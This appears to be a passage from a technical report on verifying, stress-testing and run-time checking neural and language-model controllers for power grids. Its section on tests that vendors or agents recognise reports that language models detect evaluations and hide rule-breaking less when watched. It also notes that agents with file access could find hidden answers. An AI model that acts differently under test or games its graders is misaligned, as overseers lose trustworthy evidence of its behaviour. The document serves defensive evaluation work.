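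*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the most thorough application to power limits. Optimal power flow is the calculation that finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand while keeping every generator, voltage and line within its limits. In the paper's tests, neural networks trained to imitate this calculation ran 40 to about 60,000 times faster, and their solutions had generation costs within about 4% of the conventional solution's.

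The study used test systems with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses (connection points). For each system, it generated 55,000 scenarios with every load between 60% and 100% of nominal, and kept 5,000 for testing. It compared two neural network designs. The "power" network outputs each generator's power and voltage, and a conventional program then calculates the rest of the grid's state. The "voltage" network outputs the voltage at every bus, and the line flows and generator outputs follow from those voltages by algebra.

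Each design was trained with and without a penalty on its worst-case violation. The penalty uses CROWN's bound, so it applies to the whole input domain instead of only the training examples.

The verification software can only check whether a violation can exceed a given threshold, so the researchers searched for the worst violation by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds. When a check timed out, they kept the last upper bound they had proved. The result is always a valid upper bound, but it may be well above the true worst case. They limited the whole search to 100 seconds on the two smaller systems and 300 seconds on the two larger ones.

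The table gives their results for the limit on generators' active power, in per unit (pu). On the base usually used for these test systems, 1 pu is 100 MW.

| System and design | Worst sampled, no penalty | Worst sampled, penalty | Certified bound, no penalty | Certified bound, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 57-bus voltage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
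| 118-bus power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 118-bus voltage | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300-bus power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 300-bus voltage | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793-bus power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |
| 793-bus voltage | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820.0 | 4.66 |

The true worst-case violation lies between the largest violation found by sampling and the certified bound. For the 793-bus voltage network trained with the penalty, that range is 76 to 466 MW, so the network does break the limit. For the corresponding power network, the range is 0 to 411 MW, so it may comply fully or break the limit badly, and 5,000 samples without a violation are not enough to show which.

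A certified bound above zero therefore does not show compliance. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all the operational constraints, but by this they mean that they calculated a guaranteed ceiling for each one. The same applies to the other limits they certified for the voltage networks:

| System | Bus voltage (pu), no penalty | Bus voltage (pu), penalty | Line flow, no penalty | Line flow, penalty | Reactive power (pu), no penalty | Reactive power (pu), penalty |
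|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 3.44 | 0.13 | 10.96 | 0.00 | 63.06 | 3.90 |
| 118-bus | 1.32 | 0.38 | 8.25 | 0.61 | 69.34 | 2.53 |
| 300-bus | 2.73 | 0.37 | 5.28 | 0.71 | 314.31 | 9.22 |
| 793-bus | 53.0 | 0.35 | 38.33 | 2.12 | 3,559.0 | 6.72 |

Reactive power is the part of the power flow that supports voltage without delivering energy. The researchers define line-flow violations using squared currents, so those figures are not percentage overloads. A voltage bound of 0.35 pu means the voltage could be outside its limit by up to 35% of nominal, and the researchers accept that this bound may have to be lowered before widespread use.

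The only zero in this table is for line flows on the 57-bus system. The power networks also have a certified bound of zero, not shown in the table, for generator voltages on the 118-bus system. With the penalty, their other certified bounds on generator voltage were between 0.02 and 0.10 pu.

The penalty clearly lowered the certified bounds, but how much it improved the networks' behaviour is less clear, because the sampled violations hardly changed and sometimes rose. The bound of 3,820 pu is 382,000 MW on a system with a nominal load of about 13,000 MW, so it mostly reflects how loose the calculation becomes on a network not trained to be verifiable. The paper also overstates the reduction in the power networks' generator violations. Its text gives at least 55%, but the figures in its table work out to about 45% for the 57-bus and 300-bus systems.

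The input domain explains some of the remaining gap. In the samples, loads tended to rise and fall together, as they do on a real grid. The proof lets each load vary independently, so its worst case may be a combination of demands that would never occur. A verifier could exclude such combinations, but would need good evidence that they are impossible.

Giraud and colleagues argue that generator violations matter less than voltage or line-flow violations, because software can clamp a generator's set-point at its limit but not a voltage or a line flow. This is reasonable for a single generator, but when one is clamped, another has to supply the missing power. That changes the line flows, and the paper's certified bounds, which are for the unclamped network, don't cover the new flows.

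### What the proof leaves out

The certified bounds for the voltage network apply to the grid state it predicts, which differs slightly from the state the real grid would be in. On the 793-bus system with the penalty, the predicted voltages matched the active demand at individual buses to only 84.9% on average, although total demand was within about 1.3%. Giraud and colleagues calculate that on a line with very low reactance (opposition to alternating current), a voltage error of only 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu.

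The power network avoids this mismatch because a conventional program calculates the final state. However, that program works by repeated approximation, and bound propagation can't pass through it. Line flows and most bus voltages therefore have no certified bound. In the sampled tests on the 300-bus system, the power network trained with the penalty broke line limits by up to 1.77 pu.

Either way, the proof assumes that the grid model is correct, as model predictive control does. It also assumes that the meters are accurate, since a controller that receives a false demand reading will choose an action suited to that reading rather than to the actual demand.

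*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) verifies graph neural networks, which take the grid's layout as part of their input. The method allows for bounded errors in both the bus data and the electrical properties of the lines, and was tested on power flow and optimal power flow for systems of 24, 39 and 118 buses. It assumes a fixed graph, so its proofs can cover a slightly wrong line resistance but not a disconnected line.

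A verifier would therefore need a separate proof for each layout. A network of 1,000 elements has 499,500 possible pairs of outages. At five minutes per proof, checking them all would take almost five years on one machine, although many of the proofs could run in parallel.

Some networks choose the layout themselves. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, trained networks to decide which lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. They then looked for the inputs that would leave the most demand unserved even after operators had adjusted the generators as well as possible:

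max over inputs of (min over generator adjustments of unserved demand)

To make the problem solvable, the method simplifies the physics in a way that gives the operators more freedom than they really have, and it searches for a local worst case instead of the global one. Both steps can only make the estimated damage too low, so the result is a guaranteed lower bound. The method can therefore find bad cases but cannot show that there are no worse ones. On networks with up to about 9.6 million adjustable parameters, it always found more unserved demand than random sampling did. A verifier can use it to justify rejecting a controller, but not approving one.

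The easiest gap to overlook is demand outside the range the proof covers. The two-neuron controller reduces its output as demand rises above 90 MW, and at 130 MW it would request only 30 MW. A proof for 60 to 100 MW would not reveal this. Demand is most likely to leave the range when it reaches a record on a very hot or cold day, which is also a bad time for the controller to request too little power.

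A vendor could also make a proof look much better by narrowing the range of demand it covers. When Giraud and colleagues shrank their range from both ends towards 80% of nominal, nearly all the power networks' worst-case violations fell close to zero. The voltage networks still had large certified violations, because the power equations kept the bounds loose. A verifier should therefore compare the range with several years of demand records.

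### Controllers that act over time

Optimal power flow is a snapshot, and a proof about one snapshot does not cover limits on how fast a generator may change its output. Giraud and colleagues leave these for future work. A closed-loop controller also changes the state that it will see next:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that must contain every state the plant could reach one step later under the controller. It then repeats this for each step. The calculated set is larger than the true one, and the excess carries over into the next step, so the sets can grow until they overlap the forbidden region even when the real system would never enter it.

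In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (September 2026) reported some of the best results so far on this problem. Their software, CLIPPER, refines its bounds on the plant and on the network together. They tested it on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. The required property was true in eight of these, and CLIPPER proved it in six, taking from half a second to 14 minutes. No tool solved the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four.

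This is progress, since on one vehicle problem CLIPPER took 79 seconds where an older solver took about four and a half hours. But the problems involve vehicles, aircraft and simple mechanical systems, not grids, pipelines or water networks. For a controller that acts every five seconds, like RTE's early battery design, 50 steps last just over four minutes. The proofs also cover only the steps, not the time between them.

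A proof can cover unlimited time if it finds a region that the system never leaves. Li and colleagues describe how to do this with a function V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The verifier has to show, for every state in the chosen box with V(x) < ρ, that the next state is still in the box and that:

V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₜ), with κ between 0 and 1

Since V falls at every step, the system can't leave the region where V is below ρ. If the whole region is within the operating constraints, the controller respects them as long as the model holds. The method also allows for disturbances such as changing demand, provided they stay within a stated bound. Checking a single step is enough, but someone has to find a suitable V, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

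Complete proofs of this kind exist for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports one for a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes, however, that deciding whether a closed loop will settle is in general NP-hard, even if the network has one neuron, so no known method is fast in every case. Particular controllers may still be easy to verify, especially if their designers planned for it.

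The evidence so far suggests that proofs are feasible for single decisions on medium-sized grid models and for short sequences of decisions on much smaller systems. A full proof for a learned controller running a regional grid over a day seems far beyond current methods.

### What an outside verifier needs

The verifier needs the neural network's exact weights and any code that scales its inputs or clamps its outputs, because a small change to either can alter the result. Without the weights, an outsider can only sample the controller's outputs. The verifier also needs the grid model, with its line properties, ratings and switch positions, and some way to compare that model with the real grid.

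The vendor should not choose the input domain alone. The operator knows which conditions occur, and the verifier needs records that confirm them. A short limit on computing time can also cause a provable property to be reported as "unknown". Giraud and colleagues published their code, so others can rerun their calculations with longer limits. A vendor could let a verifier do the same in private. Any retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies.

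These methods do not carry over to a large language model that operates equipment through tool calls, mainly because its input is text. Li and colleagues' software supports the functions that make up a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it needs a numerical range for each input, which free text does not have. There are also too many possible messages to check individually, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages of 100 fragments.

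Large language models are also harder to verify because of their size. The largest network that Giraud and colleagues bounded had 750 hidden units, while these models have billions of parameters, and bounds tend to loosen with every layer. A language model also generates text one fragment at a time and reads each fragment back in, so even one command requires a long chain of steps. A verifier can still write an inequality for the number in the final command, such as a set-point of 68 bar. Proving a limit on that number is feasible if a small, fixed program between the model and the equipment rejects anything above the limit.

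## Testing an agent in simulation and on real hardware

Testers run the agent and record what it does. They can do this with agents too large for any proof and with equipment that no proof covers, but the results apply only to the cases they tested.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government bodies, recommends testing in increasingly realistic settings. Operators should start on equipment built for testing, then move to realistic systems outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop tests. They should move the agent into production for further testing only after they have tested it sufficiently on those systems.

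### From recorded data to live equipment

The easiest test is to replay a few years of recorded measurements and log what the agent would have done. This quickly exposes an agent that outputs an impossible set-point or stops working when a sensor reading is missing. However, if the agent would have closed a valve at noon, the recorded pressures after noon still reflect an open valve, so replay tests each decision only on its own.

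A simulator calculates how the plant would respond to each action and feeds the result back to the agent. Testers can then catch an agent whose 200 pump decisions each look reasonable but together leave a tank empty by evening.

Stress tests add equipment failures to the simulation, such as a line that trips, a pump that won't start or a pressure sensor that sticks. Agents that do well in ordinary runs can do badly in these tests. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* reports that a top agent from a 2020 grid-control contest without such failures scored far lower in a contest where an opponent disconnected lines, while agents from the second contest did well in both. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, reports that an agent without a run-time checker averaged 164 steps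 in ordinary runs, but its runs ended within 50 steps after a forced line outage.

A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces part of the simulation with the real controllers, relays or communication equipment. Simulated commands usually arrive immediately and unchanged. A real controller may round the number in a command, refuse the command, or take several seconds to act on it. With that delay, an agent that acts every five seconds may send a second correction before the first has taken effect.

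In shadow running, the agent receives live data but its commands go only to a log, as in the shadowing period on NESO's roadmap. The plant responds to the operators, not the agent, so shadow running shares replay's main weakness. Its advantage is that the data did not exist when the vendor trained the agent. The data also include that day's switch positions, forecast errors and faulty meter readings. A tester can investigate each disagreement between the agent and the operators, whichever was right.

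Only live use shows how the actual plant responds to the agent and how staff behave once the agent is in control. An operator can start at one pumping station in mild weather, with tighter limits than the law requires and someone ready to take over. CISA still urges caution, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Public test facilities could host some of the tests that come before live use, and a live trial could run in a regulator's sandbox.

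### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of independent trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The boundary is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that an agent fails in fewer than 1 trial in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the total to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

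At one trial a day, 30,000 trials would take 82 years, so nobody can establish such a rate through shadow running or live use. A year without failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.8% of days, or three days a year. Only simulation can supply enough trials, but those trials only bound the failure rate in the simulator.

It is easy to misuse the rule by counting decisions instead of situations. A controller that acts every five seconds makes 120,960 decisions during a week-long heat wave. A vendor could count each one as a clean trial and claim a failure rate below 1 in 40,000, even though the controller has faced only one heat wave.

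The bound also doesn't cover how bad a failure might be. If a network has 5,000 samples without a violation, like some that Giraud and colleagues verified, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 0.06% for cases drawn the same way, but the rare violations could still be large.

### Finding rare failures

Testing an agent on ordinary days provides little evidence of how it handles emergencies. Suppose a serious emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, and the agent mishandles half of these emergencies but never fails otherwise. It would pass a test on 1,000 randomly chosen days about 61% of the time, and it would always pass a test that used only ordinary days.

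Testers can do better by testing the two kinds of day separately and weighting the results:

failure rate = P(emergency) × P(failure in an emergency) + P(ordinary day) × P(failure on an ordinary day)

If an agent handles 300 simulated emergencies without a failure, its failure rate in emergencies is at most about 1%. If emergencies occur on one day in 1,000, they then contribute at most one failure per 100,000 days. A random sample of days would have to cover about 300,000 days to include as many emergencies. The weakest part of this estimate is the frequency of emergencies, which has to come from weather and outage records. If emergencies are ten times as common, they contribute ten times as many failures.

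The tester can also search for failures directly by changing the demand or the timing of an outage a little at a time, in whichever direction brings the agent closer to a limit. The robustness value from signal temporal logic gives the search a number to minimise. This method can't provide a failure rate, because the tester deliberately looks where failures are likely. If the tester finds no failures, they may have looked in the wrong place. But each failure they do find is a specific case that the vendor has to explain.

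The search method strongly affects how many failures a test finds. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of searching for dangerous pairs of outages on a 39-bus test grid. Each method could check 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Random choice found 8% of the 20 worst pairs on average. Starting with the lines that were already most heavily loaded found 52%, including the single worst pair every time, while starting with the best-connected parts of the grid found none. Dangerous outage pairs are weaknesses of a grid, not of an agent, but a tester looking for an agent's failures also has to choose where to look.

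### Grid2Op and the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Grid2Op is an open-source simulator from RTE for testing agents that run a transmission grid. At each five-minute step, the agent sees the state of the grid and may switch lines, rearrange connections inside a substation or change generator output. Grid2Op then calculates the power flow. It limits how fast generators can change their output and how soon the agent may reconnect a line. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects, which can overload others. The run ends if any customers lose supply. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes environments of 5 to 118 substations, some with planned maintenance or an opponent that causes failures.

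The simulator is the basis of the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2020 competition attracted over 300 participants. On one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the other, agents faced a mix of renewable and conventional power that they had not seen in training. The organisers scored each agent on 24 undisclosed weeks, two from each month of the year. An agent that did nothing scored 0, and completing a week earned 80, with up to 20 more for cutting costs. A team from Baidu won both tracks with average scores of 59 and 51, so even the winning team must have failed to complete some weeks. Completing all 24 weeks would still have been consistent with an underlying failure rate of about 12% of weeks.

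*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a later competition in which an opponent attacked at random times so that agents couldn't learn to predict the attacks. Every entrant faced attacks at the same times and for the same durations. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes the fourth competition, which added several batteries and a large share of renewable power.

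*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the runs to a month and tested several standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The best kept a 14-bus grid running for 99% of the month on average, with help from a rule that kept it idle while every line was below 95% of capacity. On the larger grids, no algorithm averaged more than 29%. Training was limited to 48 hours, so specialised agents may do better. More worrying for a verifier, agents trained with an explicit constraint on line overloads violated it more severely than agents trained without one.

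Survival is also a poor measure of compliance. In RL2Grid, a line can stay overloaded for two steps (ten minutes) before it disconnects, so an agent could overload lines repeatedly and still survive the month.

Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge other limitations of the simulator. Its data are realistic but synthetic, and real grids can have thousands of buses. Its opponent causes random failures instead of testing every N-1 case. The simulator allows some switching that real substations can't do. Its five-minute steps are also too coarse for testing a controller that acts every few seconds.

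### Language-model agents on grid tasks

Engineers still often work by hand when a power-flow calculation finds no solution. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on this problem, using 46 cases on each of two simulated grids. In every case, one area had too little reactive power, which can lead to voltage collapse. The researchers created the cases by raising demand in that area until the calculation failed, and kept only those that a search could solve in ten moves or fewer. Each move changed one device by one step, such as a generator's voltage set-point or a transformer's voltage ratio.

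The models worked in three setups. As a chatbot, a model chose all its moves at once, without feedback. As a single agent, it could try moves in the simulator and see a ranked list of candidates before committing to one. In the multi-agent setup, three copies of the model divided up diagnosis, testing and approval. The table gives success rates for four of the models on the 89-bus grid.

| Model | Chatbot | Single agent | Multi-agent |
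|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2 did worst with tools largely because it often failed to issue its final command in the required format.

The scores of 100% don't show that voltages stayed within their limits, because Mansutti and colleagues reported voltages separately and did not count them towards "success". An agent could solve every case and break a voltage limit each time. Even 46 cases without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 6%, and that figure assumes a random sample of emergencies, whereas the researchers selected cases for variety. They also ran each configuration only once, although a language model can answer differently each time. They compared the models only with one another, so the results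 don't show how well a simple script that always chose the top-ranked move would have done.

A simple script beat the language models at finding dangerous pairs of outages. With 80 checks each, the script, which started with the most heavily loaded lines, found 52% of the 20 worst pairs, and GPT-5.5 found 30%. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may have caught up with the script. Another model, Command-R, found 13% of the worst pairs but rarely submitted its report, so only 2% counted. Mylonas and colleagues used a simplified grid model without voltage limits, so this test does not fill the gap that RestoreBench leaves.

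An agent's performance can also depend on the size of the network. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which repaired 61.5% of failure scenarios on a 14-bus grid but only 23.1% on a 57-bus grid. Its testers recalculated the power flow after each repair, so a false claim of success would not have raised the agent's score. In all three evaluations, the agents worked on snapshots and did not have to run a grid over time.

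### When the simulator is wrong

If a simulator uses the wrong pipe roughness, every run repeats that error, so even a million runs without a violation won't reveal it. An agent trained in that simulator may also have learned to rely on the error. A tester should therefore use a different simulator from the vendor's, ideally with separately written code and independently measured plant data.

The tester can estimate the simulator's error by simulating recorded events and comparing the results with the measurements. To pass, the agent needs to stay within the limit by more than that error. In the earlier pipeline example, the surge peaked 2 bar below its ceiling. The agent would pass if the simulator is accurate to within 1 bar, but the result would be inconclusive if the simulator can be wrong by 3 bar. Few operators have many recorded emergencies to compare, so the error is probably least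 certain for emergencies, where it matters most.

The grading software can be wrong as well. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) gave three agents a set of power-engineering tasks, including locating a fault from indicator readings. All three correctly named the same section of the network, but the grader marked them wrong because it was built on the false assumption that an indicator just beyond the fault would register the fault current. The benchmark's checks missed this error because the reference answers came from the same code as the grader. When every agent fails a task in the same way, Trashchenkov now treats the failure as a possible sign of a defect in the test, although it can also reflect a weakness the agents share.

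### Tests that the vendor or the agent recognises

A vendor that knows the test cases can train the agent on them, and the score no longer shows how the agent handles new ones. To prevent this, the 2020 competition let entrants practise against one hidden dataset and calculated the final score on another. Trashchenkov generates hidden cases from a private number called a seed. Anyone can read the code that makes the cases, but only someone with the seed can predict them. The three agents scored at least as well on hidden cases as on public ones, so they showed no sign of having memorised the public set.

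An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. A trained network might behave well only when its readings are unnaturally smooth, like simulated data, even if nobody intended this. Manufacturers have also designed products to behave differently under test. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with engine software that detected the official emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during the test.

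Language models may work out from the text that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though less well than people. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported the same year that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding that they had broken a rule, when they recognised a test. Neither study was about agents that operate physical equipment, so the results are a reason for caution with language-model agents but not evidence that control agents behave this way, and a small voltage controller has no concept of a test.

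A tester can make it harder for an agent to tell a simulation from live operation by sending simulated data through the same interfaces as live data, with the same noise, gaps and alarm wording. The tester can also rebuild real events in the simulator and compare the agent's decisions on the recording with its decisions on the simulated version. A consistent difference means the test is weaker, because either the simulator is inaccurate or the agent responds to something that only one version contains.

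### What to withhold and what to publish

The vendor needs to know the operating constraints, the input domain, the interfaces and the pass mark. The tester should withhold the scenarios, the seeds, the timing of failures and the grading code. Technical barriers must block the agent's access to this material, because an agent with access to files could find the answers whatever its instructions. Trashchenkov also publishes only totals for the hidden cases, since individual results would reveal the answers. A vendor whose agent fails will reasonably ask why, but a useful reply reveals too much about the case for it to be used again, so the tester needs a supply of new ones.

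Allowing repeated attempts also makes a bad agent more likely to pass. An agent with only a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The tester should therefore limit resubmissions and publish how many there were.

For anyone else to repeat the result, the tester must publish:

- the exact version of the agent and of any software around it
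- the simulator's version and settings
- the method of generating cases
- the number of trials and the rule for counting a failure
- every failure, and every run repeated after a technical fault

The software around a language model can change its test results considerably. In Trashchenkov's tests, GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 with one program controlling it and 0.44 with another. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the tester should run each case several times and publish the spread.

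A tester can keep the seed secret and still let others check the test later. Before the test, the tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the seed, a short code that commits the tester to that seed without revealing it. Afterwards the tester publishes the seed and never uses it again. Real network models are harder to share, because an attacker could use them to find where the grid or pipeline is weakest. A second tester could instead repeat the work under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would have to rely on the two testers getting the same result.

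## Checking each action before it reaches the plant

Even an agent that does well in tests will eventually face a case that nobody tested. A run-time checker deals with such cases as they arise. The agent proposes an action, and the checker, a separate and simpler component, predicts what the action would do to the plant. It then passes the action, alters it or replaces it with a fallback. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) say the checker must keep the plant within its limits and, as far as those limits allow, stay close to what the agent proposed.

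Sha uses sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* to show why checking each action can be easier than verifying the agent. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one with a proof of correctness. A small program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs late, the slow one does the sorting, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

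Physical plants are harder to check because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. A checker can instead test whether the command would leave the plant in a recoverable state.

### Four designs

| Design | What it tests | Response to a bad action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | Whether the set-point is in a fixed range | Moves it to the nearest bound | Ignores the state of the plant |
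| One-step simulation | Whether the next step would break a limit | Rejects it and uses a fallback | Misses later violations |
| Control barrier function | Whether the plant is approaching a limit too fast | Substitutes the nearest acceptable action | Needs a suitable function and fine control |
| Simplex architecture | Whether a backup controller could still recover | Hands control to the backup | Needs a proven backup |

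**Fixed bounds** take one line of code. For a pumping station with permitted set-points from 40 to 68 bar, the line is:

set-point sent = max(40, min(68, set-point proposed))

A verifier can read this line and be sure of what it does, but the line doesn't account for what else is happening in the plant. A set-point of 68 bar may be harmless while a downstream valve is open but cause a surge while the valve is closing. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the collision.

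The bounds also limit only the quantity they are set for. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learned agents that choose set-points from those that tune or replace the local controller. An agent that tunes the local controller could make the pressure swing widely while the set-point stays at 60 bar.

In **one-step simulation**, the checker runs the proposed action through a model of the plant in its current state and rejects the action if any limit would be broken at the next step. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* shows how to simulate an action up to three steps ahead where the forecasts allow it, then repeat the simulation with demand up to 10% higher, and again with chosen lines disconnected.

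That last test is close to an N-1 check, but it requires a lot of computation. Fully checking one action on a network of 1,000 elements takes 1,000 power-flow calculations. A checker that must answer within five seconds would have 5 milliseconds for each calculation on a single processor, so it would need many processors or a shorter list of contingencies.

**Control barrier functions** limit how fast the plant may approach the edge of its safe region. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe region by a function h(x) that is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. The checker accepts an action u only if:

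ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The test allows h to fall quickly when the plant is far from the edge of the region but not to fall at all at the edge, so the plant never leaves the region. If the agent's proposed action fails the test, the checker solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest action that passes.

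Take a water tank with a maximum level of 5 m. Let h = 5 − L, where L is the level in metres, and let α(h) = 0.5h per hour. The inequality then becomes:

rate of rise ≤ 0.5 × (5 − L) metres per hour

The level may rise by up to 0.5 m an hour at 4 m, but by only 0.1 m an hour at 4.8 m. If noise or a modelling error pushes the level to 5.1 m, the inequality requires it to fall by at least 0.05 m an hour. Ames and colleagues point out this self-correcting property, but a tank at 5.1 m has still exceeded its limit.

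The guarantee holds only if the checker keeps recalculating. If it recalculated only every four hours, a pump left running at the rate allowed at 4 m would take the tank to 6 m. The equipment must also be able to do what the inequality requires. A battery or a variable-speed pump can usually make small adjustments, but a transmission line is either connected or disconnected. If water flows into the tank from a source that nobody can shut off, there may be no acceptable action.

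Under the **Simplex architecture**, the agent stays in charge as long as a backup controller could still take over and keep the plant within its limits. Sha describes the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler backup could handle. Boeing developed the backup from the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied this design to a simulated microgrid. A neural network controlled the voltage from a set of solar panels, with a conventional droop controller as the backup. The researchers found a function h that is positive only in states from which the backup provably keeps the voltage within 3% of its target. Before each step, the checker hands control to the backup if:

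ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

Here ĥ is the predicted value of h one step later, and λ is the largest possible error in that prediction. The checker also switches if the plant could, within one step, leave the range of states that the calculation covers.

Damare and colleagues tested how early the checker switches by replacing the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average over 100 runs, the checker switched to the backup about three steps (9 milliseconds) before a violation, with the voltage 0.46% below its limit. That is a small margin. Switching also slows the response, because in the same grid-connected setup the backup took 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68 for the neural network.

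The proof applies to a mathematical model of the microgrid, but the tests ran on a more detailed simulator. In this setup, the model's voltages differed from the simulator's by at most 0.08%, well below 0.46%. However, λ covers only the approximation error, so the proof makes no allowance for errors in the model. It also assumes that a battery in the microgrid doesn't switch between charging and discharging.

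### What a margin for error costs

Any checker that predicts can predict wrongly. Suppose its predictions of line loading can be wrong by up to 4 percentage points in either direction. A predicted loading of 97% could then mean an actual loading of 101%, so the checker must reject anything it predicts above 96%:

highest acceptable prediction = 100% − 4% = 96%

On a line rated at 1,000 MW, that leaves 40 MW unused when the prediction is exactly right. When the prediction is 4 percentage points too high, the actual loading is 92% and 80 MW goes unused. If the line is congested for 500 hours a year and replacement power costs €30 more per MWh, an average loss of 40 MW adds up to 20,000 MWh, and the margin costs €600,000 a year. A model with half the error would save €300,000 of that.

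Grid operators already give up some line capacity to keep a margin below their limits. In a 2018 filing, NYISO, which runs New York's grid, gives the example of a line with a 1,000 MW physical limit and a 20 MW margin, which its market software treats as a 980 MW line. The Norwegian regulator NVE reports that the grid operator Statnett wanted margins of 5–14% of the security limit, with 10% as the default for new elements. Both examples concern market scheduling, not run-time checkers, but they suggest that a 4% margin would not be unusual.

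It matters whether 4 points is the largest possible error or just a large one. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 2.3% of them would exceed 4 points in the dangerous direction. An agent that held a line at a predicted 96% for every five-minute step of the year would then overload it about 2,400 times.

When an agent optimises over many possible actions, the most profitable one that passes the check may be one whose loading the checker has underestimated. Engineers who measure the checker's error on ordinary operators' decisions would then set the margin too low. A verifier should measure the error on the actions the agent chooses.

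### Malik's test on a simulated grid

Malik tested a one-step checker in Grid2Op. The agents could do nothing or disconnect a single line. When the checker predicted that an action would overload a line, it blocked the action, which counted as a veto. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours at five minutes a step. Some runs used a two-level agent, in which a learned policy chose from a list of predefined changes to the grid's layout. The results for a 14-bus grid were:

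| Test and agent | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs (30): agent alone | 164.3 | 92% | – |
| Ordinary runs: agent with checker | 187.6 | 89% | – |
| Ordinary runs: random actions with checker | 102.1 | 96% | – |
| Line outage (20): agent alone | 50.4 | 121% | 0 |
| Line outage: agent with checker | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Line outage: two-level agent with checker | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |

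After an outage, an agent with the checker survived about three times as long as one without it. But the paper's results contradict Malik's stronger claim that the design satisfies hard constraints "independently of policy quality or training distribution". With the checker in place, the most heavily loaded line still reached 114% of its limit on average. The two-level agent's average was 85%, so the quality of the agent mattered a great deal.

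The fallback probably explains much of the overload. An outage can overload a line before the agent does anything, and blocking the agent's next action leaves the overload in place. The only other actions available were to disconnect lines, which shifts their power onto other lines. The checker could block actions that would worsen the overload, but it couldn't guarantee that any available action would relieve it.

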